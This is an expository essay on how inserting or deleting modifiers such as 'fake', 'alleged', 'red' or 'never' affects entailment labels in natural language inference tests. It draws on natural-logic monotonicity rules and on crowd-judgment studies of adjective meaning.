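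Even "fake" has an apparent exception. A working watch with a forged Rolex logo is a fake watch in one sense, but it is still a watch. Guerrini, in *Keeping fake simple*, defends the traditional rule that a fake P is not a P. He defines a fake P as something that is intended to resemble a P but is not one. In the watch example, he argues, "fake" applies to an unspoken "Rolex", so the phrase means a watch that is a fake Rolex. Italian word order supports him. *Un falso orologio*, with the adjective first, can only mean an object that is not a watch, while the more usual order, with the noun first, allows both readings. English word order does not distinguish them, so when a program inserts "fake" before "watch", readers could take the phrase in either sense.

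Guerrini's definition also explains cases where the noun already has a modifier. Under the privative rule, a fake fake gun is not a fake gun, but it may or may not be a gun. It could be a real weapon disguised as a toy, or a cake in the shape of a toy gun. The rule therefore determines only how the new phrase relates to the phrase being modified, and the hypothesis may contain a different phrase.

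### The class belongs to a sense of the word

A dictionary of adjectives also has to handle words with several meanings, so Nayak and colleagues classify senses rather than words. "Apparent" is intersective when it means "visible" and plain non-subsective when it means "seeming". "Theoretical" often leaves open whether the noun applies, but theoretical physics is physics, and an assumed name is a name. According to WordNet's *wnstats* statistics page, 4,976 of its 21,479 adjectives, or about 23%, have more than one sense. If a program draws only the word from the database, the intended sense is left unspecified.

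The noun can change an adjective's effect even when the adjective's sense stays the same. A wooden table is a table, but Nayak and colleagues point out that a wooden lion is not a lion. Guerrini separates such cases from built-in privatives like "fake", which denies whatever noun follows it, whereas "stone" excludes the noun in "stone lion" but not in "stone statue". This is a problem for formal definitions that cover all nouns at once. In his lecture slides *Adjectives and semantic composition*, Potts counts an adjective as non-subsective if the subset rule fails for even one noun. Strictly applied, this would put "wooden" in the same broad class as "alleged", although the rule holds for "wooden" with most nouns. A useful screening rule would have to consider the adjective and noun together.

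Nayak and colleagues tried to automate this judgment by comparing the contexts in which a noun appears alone with those in which it follows the adjective. They expected "fake handbag" to appear in more unusual contexts than "brown handbag". Their best classifier reached an F1 score of only 29%, where 100% would mean that it found every non-subsective pair and flagged no others. Current language models would presumably do much better than these 2014 methods, but the result suggests that the classes don't match a simple pattern in how people use words.

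### Why some adverbs can be dropped

The tests also insert adverbs, many of which behave like ordinary adjectives. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight, then Jones buttered the toast. Standard logic had trouble explaining this obvious inference. A logician might treat the long sentence as a relation among five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and the short one as a relation between two. These would be different predicates, as logically unrelated as "kicked" and "admired".

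The philosopher Donald Davidson (1967), in *The Logical Form of Action Sentences*, considered one repair, which was to read the short sentence as saying that Jones buttered the toast somewhere, with something, at some time. He doubted that it would work, because nobody can say how many blanks each verb should have. His own solution was to give every verb of action one extra place, for an event. In this form, the long sentence becomes

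∃e [Buttered(Jones, the toast, e) & In(the bathroom, e) & With(a knife, e) & At(midnight, e)].

In words, there was an event in which Jones buttered the toast, it happened in the bathroom, it was done with a knife, and it happened at midnight. Each modifier adds one more statement about the event. A list of statements joined by "and" entails any shorter list made by removing some of them, so any number of modifiers can be dropped in any order. Adding a statement usually adds information that the original sentence doesn't entail, which makes the insertion pair neutral. These modifiers thus resemble intersective adjectives, but they describe events instead of people and things.

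Davidson set "slowly" aside. In his example, Susan crosses the Channel in fifteen hours, which sounds slow until she adds that she swam. If the crossing and the swim were the same event, that event would be both slow and fast. Later versions of the theory treat this like the small elephant, by measuring "slow" against a comparison class, so the event was slow for a crossing and fast for a swim. As long as the comparison class stays fixed, "slowly" becomes one more statement about the event, and a tester can safely drop it.

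Davidson also treated "deliberately" separately, because he took it to relate an action to the beliefs and attitudes of the person who performed it. Jones might, for example, have buttered the toast by mistake, thinking it was his hairbrush. "Jones deliberately buttered the toast" still entails that he buttered it, but for a different reason, so a program that sorted adverbs only by whether they describe events would need another rule for "deliberately".

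### Adverbs that behave otherwise

Other adverbs cannot describe the event, because there may not have been one. If Jones allegedly buttered the toast, perhaps nobody buttered it. If he almost buttered it, he did not butter it, so there was no buttering for "almost" to describe.

| Kind of adverb | Examples | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes how the event happened | slowly, quietly | Neutral | Entailment |
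| Raises a degree | very, extremely | Neutral | Entailment |
| Reports a claim or judges its likelihood | allegedly, probably | Neutral | Neutral |
| Marks a near miss | almost, nearly | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Denies | never | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The third row corresponds to plain non-subsective adjectives and the last two to privative ones. As with the adjectives, the neutral labels under insertion are defaults. For example, deleting "possibly" gives the same label as deleting "probably", but inserting "possibly" gives an entailment in strict logic, because anything that happened was possible.

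"Hardly" belongs in different rows depending on the sentence. "The water is hardly hot" effectively means that it is not hot, but someone who hardly ate did eat a little. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (Lorge and Pierrehumbert, 2023) ranks "hardly" lowest of eight adverbs of degree, on a scale that ends with "completely". It also ranks eight adverbs of frequency, from "never" to "always", and eight of likelihood, from "maybe" to "definitely". Strict comparisons work only within a scale. Very cold water is at least somewhat cold, but we can't infer from this whether it is often cold.

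They also point out that "always" and "never" have opposite meanings but can occur in much the same contexts. A naturalness filter would therefore accept both "The dog always barks" and "The dog never barks", though only the second contradicts "The dog barks".

The labels in both tables are strict, but NLI datasets often use a looser standard, under which a sentence entails whatever a reader would normally infer from it. Lorge and Pierrehumbert give an example from the corpus of Williams, Nangia and Bowman, in which a sentence saying that people began to form a line counts as entailing that they formed one, although something might have interrupted them. By that standard, some annotators would presumably infer that a man crossed the road from a sentence saying he "probably" did. The rules are most reliable where the two standards agree, as they do for "slowly" and "never".

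### How often a random draw finds a problem adjective

Textbooks illustrate the dangers of modifiers with words like "fake" and "alleged", so it is natural to suspect these words when a random insertion changes the correct label. Nayak and colleagues collected 60 of these non-subsective adjectives from earlier research, synonyms and related forms, and a classifier's output, which makes it possible to estimate how often they occur. Pavlick and Callison-Burch later sorted the list into 24 privative adjectives and 36 plain non-subsective ones.

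WordNet, from which the program of Atanasova and colleagues draws its random words, has 21,479 adjectives. If each is equally likely to come up, the chance of drawing one on the list is

60 / 21,479 ≈ 0.28%,

or about 1 in 358. Another copy of WordNet's *wnstats* gives 22,141 adjectives, which lowers the figure only to 0.27%. The 60 also include three prefixes ("anti-", "ex-" and "pseudo-") and five words that the researchers themselves mark as subsective in the taxonomic sense, such as "erroneous", since an erroneous attribution is still an attribution. Without these eight, the chance is about 0.24%.

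The list is certainly incomplete, since it lacks "bogus", "purported" and "prospective", for example. The classifier was no more accurate than always guessing the more common class, but the researchers found 15 new non-subsective adjectives among its mistakes. Those make up a quarter of the final list, which suggests that there are more to find. Even if the true number were 600, a randomly chosen adjective would have less than a 3% chance of being non-subsective.

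The counterfactual test tries 16 insertions on each input, so an input is more likely to receive one of these words than that figure suggests. If all 16 were adjectives, about 4% of inputs would receive at least one word from the list of 60. With 600 such words in WordNet, the share would be about 36%. An incomplete list could therefore affect this test considerably, even though few individual edits would involve these words.

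It is also unrealistic to assume equal chances for the later tests, because they filter out unnatural sentences. Much of WordNet consists of rare technical adjectives that a filter would reject with most nouns, while "former" and "potential" fit many nouns. Non-subsective words therefore probably make up a larger share of the surviving edits than of the raw draws, though the published figures do not show how much larger.

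Adverbs are harder to count because the list does not cover them. WordNet has 4,481 adverbs, and if we guess that 100 of them behave like "allegedly", "almost" or "never", those would make up about 2%.

Ordinary adjectives can change a label far more often than the listed ones. Roughly a third of SNLI pairs are entailments. If a third of the random insertions in those pairs fall in the hypothesis, they make up about 11% of all insertions, or 40 times the listed adjectives' share. Most would turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one by adding a detail that the premise does not supply. Even with 600 non-subsective adjectives in the database, these ordinary insertions would outnumber insertions of non-subsective adjectives by about four to one. A screening program that blocked every word on the list would still allow "red", "tall" and "wooden", and so would miss most of the edits that change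 the correct answer.

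## The view that meaning rules decide: where the word is inserted

"Red" is an intersective adjective wherever it appears, yet in the guitar example it preserved the entailment when added to the premise and broke it when added to the hypothesis. Semanticists explain the difference by position. A more specific expression makes the whole sentence stronger in some positions and weaker in others.

The idea is much older than NLI. Medieval logicians had a general account of the contexts in which a reasoner may replace a term with a narrower or broader one (van Benthem, 2007, *A Brief History of Natural Logic*). In the 1980s, van Benthem and others developed this into *natural logic*, a way of reasoning with ordinary sentences without first translating them into formulas.

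### Upward and downward positions

An edit strengthens a sentence if the result entails the original, and weakens it if the original entails the result. "A brown dog barked" is stronger than "A dog barked", because the first entails the second but not the other way round. A position is *upward* if a more specific expression there strengthens the sentence, and *downward* if it weakens the sentence. A subsective modifier makes the phrase it joins more specific, so a tester who knows whether the position is upward or downward also knows whether inserting the modifier strengthens or weakens the sentence.

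The direction often depends on a quantifier, a word such as "some" or "every". Semanticists treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. If A is the set of dogs and B is the set of things that barked, then

- "Some dog barked" means A ∩ B ≠ ∅
- "Every dog barked" means A ⊆ B
- "No dog barked" means A ∩ B = ∅
- "Exactly two dogs barked" means |A ∩ B| = 2.

Inserting "brown" before "dog" narrows the set of dogs. "Some brown dog barked" entails "Some dog barked", so "some" is upward in its noun position. "Every" is downward in its noun position, because "Every dog barked" entails "Every brown dog barked", but upward in its verb phrase position, because "Every dog barked loudly" entails "Every dog barked". If no dog barked, then no brown dog barked and no dog barked loudly, so "no" is downward in both positions.

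"Exactly two" is neither upward nor downward. Suppose two brown dogs and a black one barked. Then "Exactly two brown dogs barked" is true and "Exactly two dogs barked" is false. If one brown dog and one black dog barked, the second sentence is true and the first is false. Neither entails the other, so inserting "brown" neither strengthens nor weakens the sentence. The same is true of inserting "loudly".

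Icard and Moss (2014) list these patterns and several others in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*. Their list gives the following results for the two insertions.

| Quantifier | Adding "brown" before the noun | Adding "loudly" to the verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| some, at least two | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| every | Weakens | Strengthens |
| no, at most two | Weakens | Weakens |
| not every | Strengthens | Weakens |
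| most | Neither | Strengthens |
| few | Neither | Weakens |
| exactly two | Neither | Neither |

They call a function f *monotone* if a ≤ b guarantees f(a) ≤ f(b), and *antitone* if a ≤ b guarantees f(b) ≤ f(a). Between words, ≤ means "is at least as specific as", and between sentences it means "entails". In arithmetic, 7 + x is monotone because it grows as x grows, −x is antitone because it shrinks as x grows, and the absolute value |x| is neither because it may grow or shrink.

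### Several operators in one sentence

When a sentence contains more than one such word, their effects combine like plus and minus signs, so that two reversals cancel out. Van Benthem illustrates this with "No mortal man can slay every dragon". To find the sign of each word, start from the whole sentence and work inward:

1. The whole sentence has a plus.
2. "No" reverses both of its positions, so "mortal man" and "can slay every dragon" each get a minus.
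3. "Can" and "slay" reverse nothing, so "every dragon" keeps its minus.
4. "Every" reverses its noun position, so "dragon" gets a plus.

We can use the signs to predict whether an insertion weakens or strengthens the sentence. Adding "young" before "man" weakens it, because a claim about all mortal men covers the young ones. Adding "easily" before "slay" also weakens it, because someone who cannot slay every dragon cannot easily do so. But adding "red" before "dragon" strengthens it, because if no mortal man can slay all the red dragons, none can slay all the dragons.

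This assumes the ordinary reading, on which no mortal man can slay all the dragons. On a less natural reading, the sentence means that every dragon is one that no mortal man can slay. "Every" is then outside the scope of "no", and "dragon" gets a minus, so adding "red" weakens the sentence. A program that assigns signs therefore has to choose a reading first.

Prepositions can also reverse the direction. In *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*, Sánchez Valencia (1991) notes that "without a knife" entails "without a sharp knife". When such a phrase falls under "no", the two reversals cancel out. In Icard and Moss's example, "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails the same sentence with "keen" removed, so adding "keen" strengthens the sentence, as it would if the sentence contained neither "no" nor "without". A non-monotone operator removes the direction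 altogether. In "Exactly two men without hats are singing", "without" reverses the direction for "hats", but "exactly two" then makes it impossible to say whether a more specific word strengthens or weakens the sentence.

Sánchez Valencia proved that this kind of marking is sound, meaning that an expression marked plus is in an upward position and one marked minus is in a downward position. The proof builds the sentence up from its parts and shows that each step preserves or reverses the ordering as its signs indicate. The converse can fail, so a position can have a definite direction that the marking procedure does not find. In "p and not p", the two occurrences of p have opposite signs, but replacing p throughout with something weaker still produces a sentence that the original entails, because a contradiction entails everything.

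### From positions to labels

Once a tester knows whether an edit strengthens or weakens a sentence, the original NLI label limits which labels the edited pair can have. Let P be the premise and H the hypothesis, with P′ and H′ as their edited versions. The table assumes that P and P′ each describe a possible situation.

| Effect of the edit | An entailment can become | A neutral pair can become | A contradiction can become |
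|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the premise | Entailment only | Any label | Contradiction only |
| Weakens the premise | Entailment or neutral | Neutral only | Neutral or contradiction |
| Strengthens the hypothesis | Any label | Neutral or contradiction | Contradiction only |
| Weakens the hypothesis | Entailment only | Entailment or neutral | Any label |

The label is guaranteed to stay the same in five of the twelve cells and may change in the other seven. The premise supplies information, so strengthening it cannot undo a conclusion it already settled, and weakening it cannot settle one it left open. The hypothesis is a claim to check against that information, so strengthening it makes it harder to establish and easier to refute.

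A neutral pair stays neutral when its premise is replaced with a weaker one. Suppose the weaker premise P′ entailed the hypothesis H. The original premise P entails P′, so P would also entail H, and the original pair would not have been neutral. The same argument with "not H" in place of H rules out contradiction.

If the premise of an entailment is possible, weakening it can make the pair neutral but cannot make it a contradiction. The original premise P entails both the hypothesis H and the weakened premise P′. If P′ entailed "not H", P would entail both H and "not H", which only an impossible sentence can do. An example of a pair becoming neutral is that "Every child is wearing a hat" entails "Every tall boy is wearing a hat", but "Every short child is wearing a hat" does not.

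The following examples illustrate the other four guaranteed cells. Adding "red" before "guitar" in the premise keeps the original entailment. If "A dog is asleep" and "A dog is running" are about the same dog, they contradict each other, and they still do after "brown" is added to either one. "Nobody is wearing a hat" entails "No child is wearing a hat", and also "No tall child is wearing a hat".

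In the open cells, the outcome depends on the inserted word. The next table gives an example for each open cell. The third column shows possible insertions and the label each produces under the same-scene convention.

| Premise and hypothesis | Original label and edit | New label |
|---|---|---|
| "A man is holding a drink" / "A man is holding a hot drink" | Neutral, premise strengthened before "drink" | "hot": entailment; "large": neutral; "iced": contradiction |
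| "Every child is wearing a hat" / "Every tall boy is wearing a hat" | Entailment, premise weakened before "child" | "tall": entailment; "short": neutral |
| "No child is wearing a hat" / "A tall boy is wearing a hat" | Contradiction, premise weakened before "child" | "tall": contradiction; "short": neutral |
| "A man is playing a black guitar" / "A man is playing a guitar" | Entailment, hypothesis strengthened before "guitar" | "black": entailment; "old": neutral; "red": contradiction |
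| "A man is wearing a black suit" / "A tall man is wearing a suit" | Neutral, hypothesis strengthened before "suit" | "new": neutral; "blue": contradiction |
| "No tall child is wearing a hat" / "No child is wearing a hat" | Neutral, hypothesis weakened before "child" | "tall": entailment; "short": neutral |
| "The only child in a hat is tall" / "No child is wearing a hat" | Contradiction, hypothesis weakened before "child" | "short": entailment; "blond": neutral; "tall": contradiction |

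Even an open cell can expose an error, because neither kind of premise edit can turn an entailment into a contradiction or a contradiction into an entailment. If the original pair is an entailment and the model answers "contradiction" after such an edit, the tester knows the model is wrong without reading the edited sentence.

### Seven relations instead of three labels

The rules so far cover only modifiers that narrow a phrase, so they don't cover words like "former", because a former student is not a kind of student. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) handles such words by tracking exclusion between expressions as well as containment. It distinguishes seven relations between the sets x and y that two expressions pick out, where U is the set of everything under discussion.

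| Relation | Definition | Example | NLI label, if x is the premise and y the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (≡) | x = y | couch, sofa | Entailment |
| Forward entailment (⊏) | x ⊂ y | crow, bird | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment (⊐) | x ⊃ y | European, French | Neutral |
| Negation (^) | No overlap, and together they make up U | human, nonhuman | Contradiction |
| Alternation (\|) | No overlap, but something lies outside both | cat, dog | Contradiction |
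| Cover (‿) | They overlap, and together they make up U | animal, nonhuman | Neutral |
| Independence (#) | None of the above | hungry, hippo | Neutral |

For whole sentences, the sets are sets of possible situations. For example, two sentences stand in alternation if they cannot both be true but can both be false.

The method has three steps. The first is to find the relation that the edit creates between the old and new phrases. Changing "car" to "red car" gives reverse entailment, "student" to "former student" gives alternation, and "spy" to "alleged spy" gives independence. MacCartney and Manning acknowledge that they have no complete classification of such words. The second step is to work out how the rest of the sentence affects this relation. "Not" swaps forward entailment with reverse entailment, and alternation with cover. The third step is to combine the result with the relation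 that already held between premise and hypothesis. For example, a fish is not a human, and "nonhuman" covers everything that isn't human, so every fish is nonhuman.

Their table for this last step, which they call joining, yields all twelve cells of the label table. It also determines the label in some cases where the three labels alone do not. If the premise and hypothesis mean the same thing, adding a detail in an upward position of the hypothesis always makes the pair neutral, provided that the detail narrows the claim. The premise "No child is wearing a hat" is the exact negation of the hypothesis "A child is wearing a hat". Adding "tall" before "child" in the premise also makes the pair neutral, because a short child might be wearing a hat. Results like these could supply the new labels that contrast tests need.

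The second step shows why "fake" and "former" need care in captions. "Every" preserves alternation in its verb phrase, so "Every guest is a former student" contradicts "Every guest is a student" as long as there is at least one guest. "Some" does not preserve it, since, in MacCartney and Manning's example, someone can be early while someone else is late. For the same reason, the earlier sentences about Ann's fake watch are independent unless the same-scene convention applies.

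The twelve-cell table can accommodate the convention because it starts from whatever label the annotators gave. But it holds only if the new word doesn't change who or what the sentence is about. Suppose the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A person is jogging". An annotator who takes them to describe the same person will choose contradiction. If the hypothesis becomes "A female person is jogging", the annotator may imagine a second person and choose neutral, although the table guarantees contradiction.

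Joining also works better for single edits than for long series of them, which is a reason to keep edits minimal. Of the 49 pairs of relations, 17 leave more than one relation possible when joined. MacCartney and Manning found that if relations are drawn at random, it takes only five joins on average before nothing is known about how the first expression relates to the last.

### How many random insertions the rules can guarantee

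The table can be used to calculate how often a random insertion is certain to preserve the label. The figures below are new calculations, not published measurements, and they assume simplified caption data in which every position is upward, every inserted modifier is subsective, the three labels are equally common, and premises stay possible after the edit. Let s be the share of insertions that fall in the premise, assumed to be the same for each label.

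Every insertion then strengthens the sentence it enters. A contradiction keeps its label wherever the word goes. An entailment is certain to keep its label only if the word goes into the premise, which happens in a share s of cases. A neutral pair has no guarantee in either place. The average over the three labels is

(1 + s + 0) / 3 = (1 + s) / 3.

The rules guarantee the label for a third of the edits if all the insertions are in hypotheses, and for two-thirds if they are all in premises. If half the insertions are in premises, the share is half. If two-thirds are, as in the earlier estimate for SNLI, it is about 56%.

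Under these assumptions, no neutral item is guaranteed to keep its label. Only weakening the premise is certain to keep a neutral pair neutral, and a subsective modifier weakens the premise only in a downward position. Some captions have such positions. For instance, adding "clean" before "shirt" in "A man without a shirt is running" weakens the sentence. But captions mostly describe what is in a photo, so "no", "every" and "without" are presumably uncommon.

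Allowing for downward positions does not raise the total. If a share d of the positions in both premises and hypotheses are downward, the guaranteed share becomes

(1 + s(1 − d)) / 3.

In premises, inserting the word in a downward position is guaranteed to preserve the label of neutral pairs, instead of entailments and contradictions. In hypotheses, it is guaranteed to preserve the label of entailments instead of contradictions, so the total stays the same. With s at 0.5 and d at 0.1, the share falls from 50% to about 48%.

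A label can stay the same even when the rules don't guarantee it. If the premise is the one about the man with the guitar and the hypothesis is "A man is playing for money", the pair is neutral, and it remains neutral if the guitar is red, old or wooden. Most adjectives are irrelevant to what a neutral hypothesis leaves open, so most insertions into neutral pairs probably don't change the label. With two-thirds of insertions in premises, about 44% of all edits have no guarantee. Neutral pairs account for 33 percentage points of this, and the other 11 are entailments with an edited hypothesis, most of which do become neutral. Many of the labels that change are therefore probably in this smaller group.

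A tester could avoid the cases where the label isn't guaranteed to stay the same by editing only the premises of entailments and either sentence of a contradiction. For simple captions, this would give an invariance test whose labels need no further checking, as long as the assumptions hold. But the test would have no neutral items, so it couldn't detect when a model wrongly changes its answer from "neutral" after an irrelevant word is added.

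### Where the rules fail

Even simple captions can break the assumption that every position is upward. Sánchez Valencia leaves the noun position after "the" without a sign, because "the dog" requires there to be exactly one dog. "The brown dog is barking" may be true in a yard with two dogs, where "The dog is barking" is not straightforwardly true. Numbers can also break the assumption. Adding "brown" to "two dogs" strengthens the sentence if "two" means at least two, but not if the reader takes it to mean exactly two.

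An adjective already in the sentence can also interfere with an insertion. Sánchez Valencia treats the position after "male" as upward but gives the position after "small" no fixed direction, because the standard for "small" can shift when the noun changes. Van Benthem points out that "best friend" entails neither "best girlfriend" nor "best acquaintance". In the counterfactual test, the random insertion program puts adjectives before nouns. If it puts one directly before the noun, after an existing adjective, "A tall giraffe is eating" may become "A tall young giraffe is eating". A giraffe that is tall for its age may not be tall for a giraffe, so the edit has not strengthened the sentence, although "young" normally narrows a noun.

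Van Benthem gives the "if" clause of a conditional as an example of a downward position. Someone who promises to cure any ache if you have one has also promised to cure a headache if you have one. But "If John had gone to Paris, he would have become a good chef" does not seem to entail "If John had *briefly* gone to Paris, he would have become a good chef". On an influential approach that goes back to David Lewis, a conditional concerns only some of the situations in which its "if" clause is true, namely those most like the actual one. Adding "briefly" can change which situations those are, so the original sentence no longer guarantees the new one. In *Polarity in Conditionals and Conditional like Constructions*, Hsieh (2012) examines what happens when this approach is combined with the theory that words such as "any" require downward positions.

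**Generics** are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) classify the step from "Birds fly" to "White birds fly" as a default inference, which is reasonable until further information defeats it. The step to "Flightless birds fly" has the same form but a false conclusion. English doesn't mark generics with a special word. "Birds are outside my tent" is about some particular birds, so its noun position is upward, while the same position in "Birds fly" has no reliable direction.

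Default inferences can also make the label table wrong under the looser standard of entailment that NLI datasets often use. By that standard, "A bird is sitting on a branch" might entail "The bird can fly". Adding "injured" before "bird" strengthens the premise, but a sensible annotator would no longer choose entailment. The guarantee in the table's first cell holds only for strict entailment, which new information cannot overturn.

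MacCartney and Manning assign no direction to the positions after attitude verbs such as "think" and "want". Someone who wants a free piano may not want a piano if they have to pay for it, so adding "free" does not strengthen "Ann wants a piano". Some other verbs that take a verb do have a direction. "Force" is upward, since forcing someone to tango is forcing them to dance, and "refuse" is downward, since refusing to dance includes refusing to tango. A rule-based screen would need this information for each verb.

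**Superlatives and "only".** If Ann is the tallest girl in the class, it doesn't follow that she is the tallest Spanish girl, because she may not be Spanish. If we also know that she is Spanish, it does follow. "Only" works in much the same way. As Hsieh explains in *On the Non-Licensing of NPIs in the Only-Focus*, "Only John ate vegetables" does not entail "Only John ate kale", because John may have eaten some other vegetable.

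This was awkward for linguists because "any" and "ever" mostly occur in downward positions, yet "Only John ate any vegetables" is good English. In *NPI Licensing, Strawson Entailment, and Context Dependency*, von Fintel (1999) proposed a weaker relation, named after the philosopher Peter Strawson. One sentence *Strawson-entails* another if the first, together with whatever the second presupposes, entails the second. "Only John ate kale" presupposes that John ate kale. If he did, and nobody else ate any vegetables, then only John ate kale, so the position of "vegetables" is downward by this standard. In *A note on (Strawson) entailment*, Sharvit (2017) used the relation to redefine entailment itself, because the classical definition does not handle sentences that lack a truth value when something they presuppose is false.

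A tester who uses "only" has to choose between these standards. Suppose the premise and hypothesis are both "Only John ate vegetables", and a program adds "green" before "vegetables" in the hypothesis. Under strict entailment, the pair becomes neutral, since John may have eaten nothing but carrots. Under Strawson entailment, it remains an entailment, because this standard assumes the new hypothesis's presupposition that John ate green vegetables. The correct label therefore depends on whether the reader accepts that presupposition.

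## The view that only readers in context can decide

Changing "laugh" to "bitter laugh" adds a claim to "Again his laugh echoed in the gorge", where nothing suggests that the man was bitter, but adds very little to "Her laugh was rather derisive", where readers already imagine an unpleasant laugh. The adjective, noun and position are the same in both sentences, so a rule that considers only these must treat the two edits alike. Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, use this example to argue that the effect of an adjective depends on context and common sense, and that no program can simply look it up in a dictionary. If they are right, a list of adjectives isn't enough to establish that an edit is valid.

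### One added adjective in four kinds of text

They tested the idea on news, photo captions, online arguments and fiction. From each source they took the 100 nouns that occur with the largest number of different adjectives, and the ten most common adjectives for each noun. For every adjective-noun pair they found three sentences in which the noun had no adjective, and inserted the adjective from the pair. They skipped sentences with obvious reversing words such as "not" and "every".

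Three crowd workers then rated each edit from 1 (the original sentence definitely contradicts the new one) to 5 (the original definitely entails the new one). Their instructions were to use their best judgment about what was likely, not to look for strict proof. They also rated the reverse inference, from the sentence with the adjective to the one without. If both inferences hold, the adjective does not change that sentence's meaning. If only the reverse inference holds, the adjective restricts the noun, as the classical theory predicts.

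The researchers had 5,560 pairs after discarding unclear cases. The adjective restricted the noun in the vast majority of captions, but in the online arguments, 36% of the insertions produced an equivalent sentence. One reason may be that captions name concrete things, which come in many colours and sizes, while people arguing online write about problems, answers and facts.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch found two patterns among the adjectives that added nothing. Some described a typical example of the noun. People readily infer that a beach is a sandy beach, and that someone who has a baby has a little baby. But someone who has control does not have little control, so "little" produces an entailment with one noun and a contradiction with the other. ("Little" in "little control" arguably means "not much" and is a different word, but a program that inserts words from a list treats the two as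 the same.) Other adjectives matched what readers assume about anything worth mentioning. Readers assume that problems are current and huge and that answers are correct, so "false" before "answer" tends to produce a contradiction.

Sometimes the rest of the sentence supplied the information. For example, an attack that killed at least 12 civilians was a deadly attack. In a sentence where red numbers spell out a team's record as 9–2, calling the record "perfect" creates a contradiction, even though "perfect" is an ordinary subsective adjective.

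The caption result is reassuring for testers who use SNLI because it supports the earlier estimate that most adjectives added to an entailed hypothesis make the pair neutral. The same assumption would fail for more than a third of such insertions in online arguments. The study probably overstates the problem for random insertion, though, because it used the most common adjectives for each noun, and a random draw from WordNet will rarely put "sandy" before "beach". A naturalness filter may bring the problem back, since a judge who prefers natural phrases will presumably prefer "sandy beach" to "fiscal beach".

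A pilot study showed that it also matters whether the original sentence contained the adjective. The researchers took 500 adjective-noun phrases from news text and compared sentences that originally contained the whole phrase with sentences that contained only the noun. When they removed an original adjective, readers could often infer it from the rest of the sentence. For example, a sentence about investor confidence in the US financial system is still about the financial system without the word "financial". Deleting a word from a natural sentence may therefore change its meaning less than inserting the same word elsewhere would.

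### A pattern that no relation between sets can produce

In about 5% of the pairs, workers judged that adding the adjective contradicted the original sentence, but that the original followed from the version with the adjective. In one example, Bush was travelling to Michigan to make remarks on the economy. Workers thought this contradicted the version with "Japanese economy", since a US president was unlikely to go to Michigan to discuss Japan's economy. But when they started from the version with "Japanese", they agreed that he was going to talk about the economy.

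These judgments make sense if readers first decide which economy the premise is about. "The economy" suggests the American one, which rules out the Japanese one. "The Japanese economy" specifies which economy is meant, and the shorter hypothesis then refers back to it. Read as statements about sets, the judgments make no sense, because every Japanese economy would be an economy but no economy would be a Japanese one. The instructions were to judge whether the second sentence was true or described the same scenario, which encouraged readers to assume a shared referent, much like the same-scene convention in SNLI. Even an adjective as harmless as "Japanese" can therefore cause a contradiction by conflicting with a reader's guess about what the sentence refers to.

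### Sixty adjectives that should have broken the inference

In a second study from 2016, Pavlick and Callison-Burch studied the 60 non-subsective adjectives whose predicted labels appeared earlier. They searched news text for ten sentences with each adjective, each with a different noun, and made a second version of each sentence without the adjective. Five crowd workers who had passed a test on simple inferences judged the inferences between the two versions in both directions. Almost all of the 100 random adjective-noun phrases in the control group were subsective.

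| Kind of adjective | Deletion: predicted | Deletion: judged | Insertion: predicted | Insertion: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (nearly all subsective) | Entailment | Entailment in 96% | Neutral | Neutral in 73% |
| Plain non-subsective | Neutral | Entailment in 80% | Neutral | Mostly neutral |
| Privative | Contradiction | Entailment surprisingly often | Contradiction | Often contradiction |

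The rule for deleting ordinary adjectives did very well, but the default for inserting them failed in 27% of cases, which fits the first study. Most surprisingly, workers treated "alleged" and "expected" almost like ordinary adjectives such as "red". When told that a policy deals with an expected surge in unemployment, for example, they concluded that it deals with a surge in unemployment.

Suppose a contrast test starts with the same sentence as premise and hypothesis, and a program then adds a plain non-subsective adjective to the premise. Under the classical rule, the correct label is now neutral, so the tester would mark a model wrong for still answering "entailment". Judging by these results, most readers would also answer "entailment".

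Privative adjectives often behaved asymmetrically. Workers took "ID" to exclude "fake ID", but took "fake ID" to entail "ID". The noun also affected the result. A mock debate contains real arguments, so someone who took part in one took part in a debate. A mock execution leaves the prisoner alive, so it hardly counts as an execution. Pavlick and Callison-Burch concluded that the adjective's class matters less than which properties of the noun are relevant in the sentence and whether the thing described has them.

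### One phrase in two contexts

Both of those studies asked about whole sentences. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, describe ratings they had collected by asking more direct questions, such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" They combined 102 nouns with six adjectives that linguists usually call privative and six they usually call subsective, and kept the 798 combinations that made sense. Twelve people rated each combination on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

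Ratings for the supposedly privative adjectives depended heavily on the noun. Nobody thought that a counterfeit dollar bill was a dollar bill, but a fake watch usually counted as a watch. Ratings for "fake crowd" varied widely. The subsective adjectives were more predictable, with some odd exceptions. For example, people disagreed about whether a homemade cat is a cat, presumably because some imagined a knitted one.

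Unfamiliar phrases alone do not explain this disagreement. Of the 798 combinations, 180 never appeared in a very large collection of web text, yet people gave similar answers about many of them. Ross and colleagues take this as evidence that readers work out the meaning of a new phrase from its parts. It also counts against the strongest version of the contextual view, because readers often agreed without seeing any context.

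In the next experiment, the researchers supplied contexts for 28 phrases. For each phrase, they wrote two stories of about 50 words that pointed to opposite answers without stating either. In one story about a "fake concert", a band claims tax losses for a concert that never took place. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert to hire a venue that bans political rallies, and a band plays to a happy audience. People tended to say that the second event was a concert but the first was not. Across the 28 phrases, both kinds of story shifted the ratings significantly from those people gave without context.

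The experiment shows that for some phrases, the adjective and noun together do not settle whether the thing described is an instance of the noun. It used phrases that had already divided readers, so it does not show that the right context could lead readers to count a counterfeit dollar as a dollar. An NLI premise is usually one sentence, and few captions would indicate whether the band at a fake concert actually played.

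### Whether similar phrases can fill the gaps

A tester who gives up on listing adjectives might list adjective-noun pairs instead. No list could cover every pair, but the tester could fill the gaps by analogy. For example, if a counterfeit watch is a watch and a counterfeit purse is a purse, then a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf.

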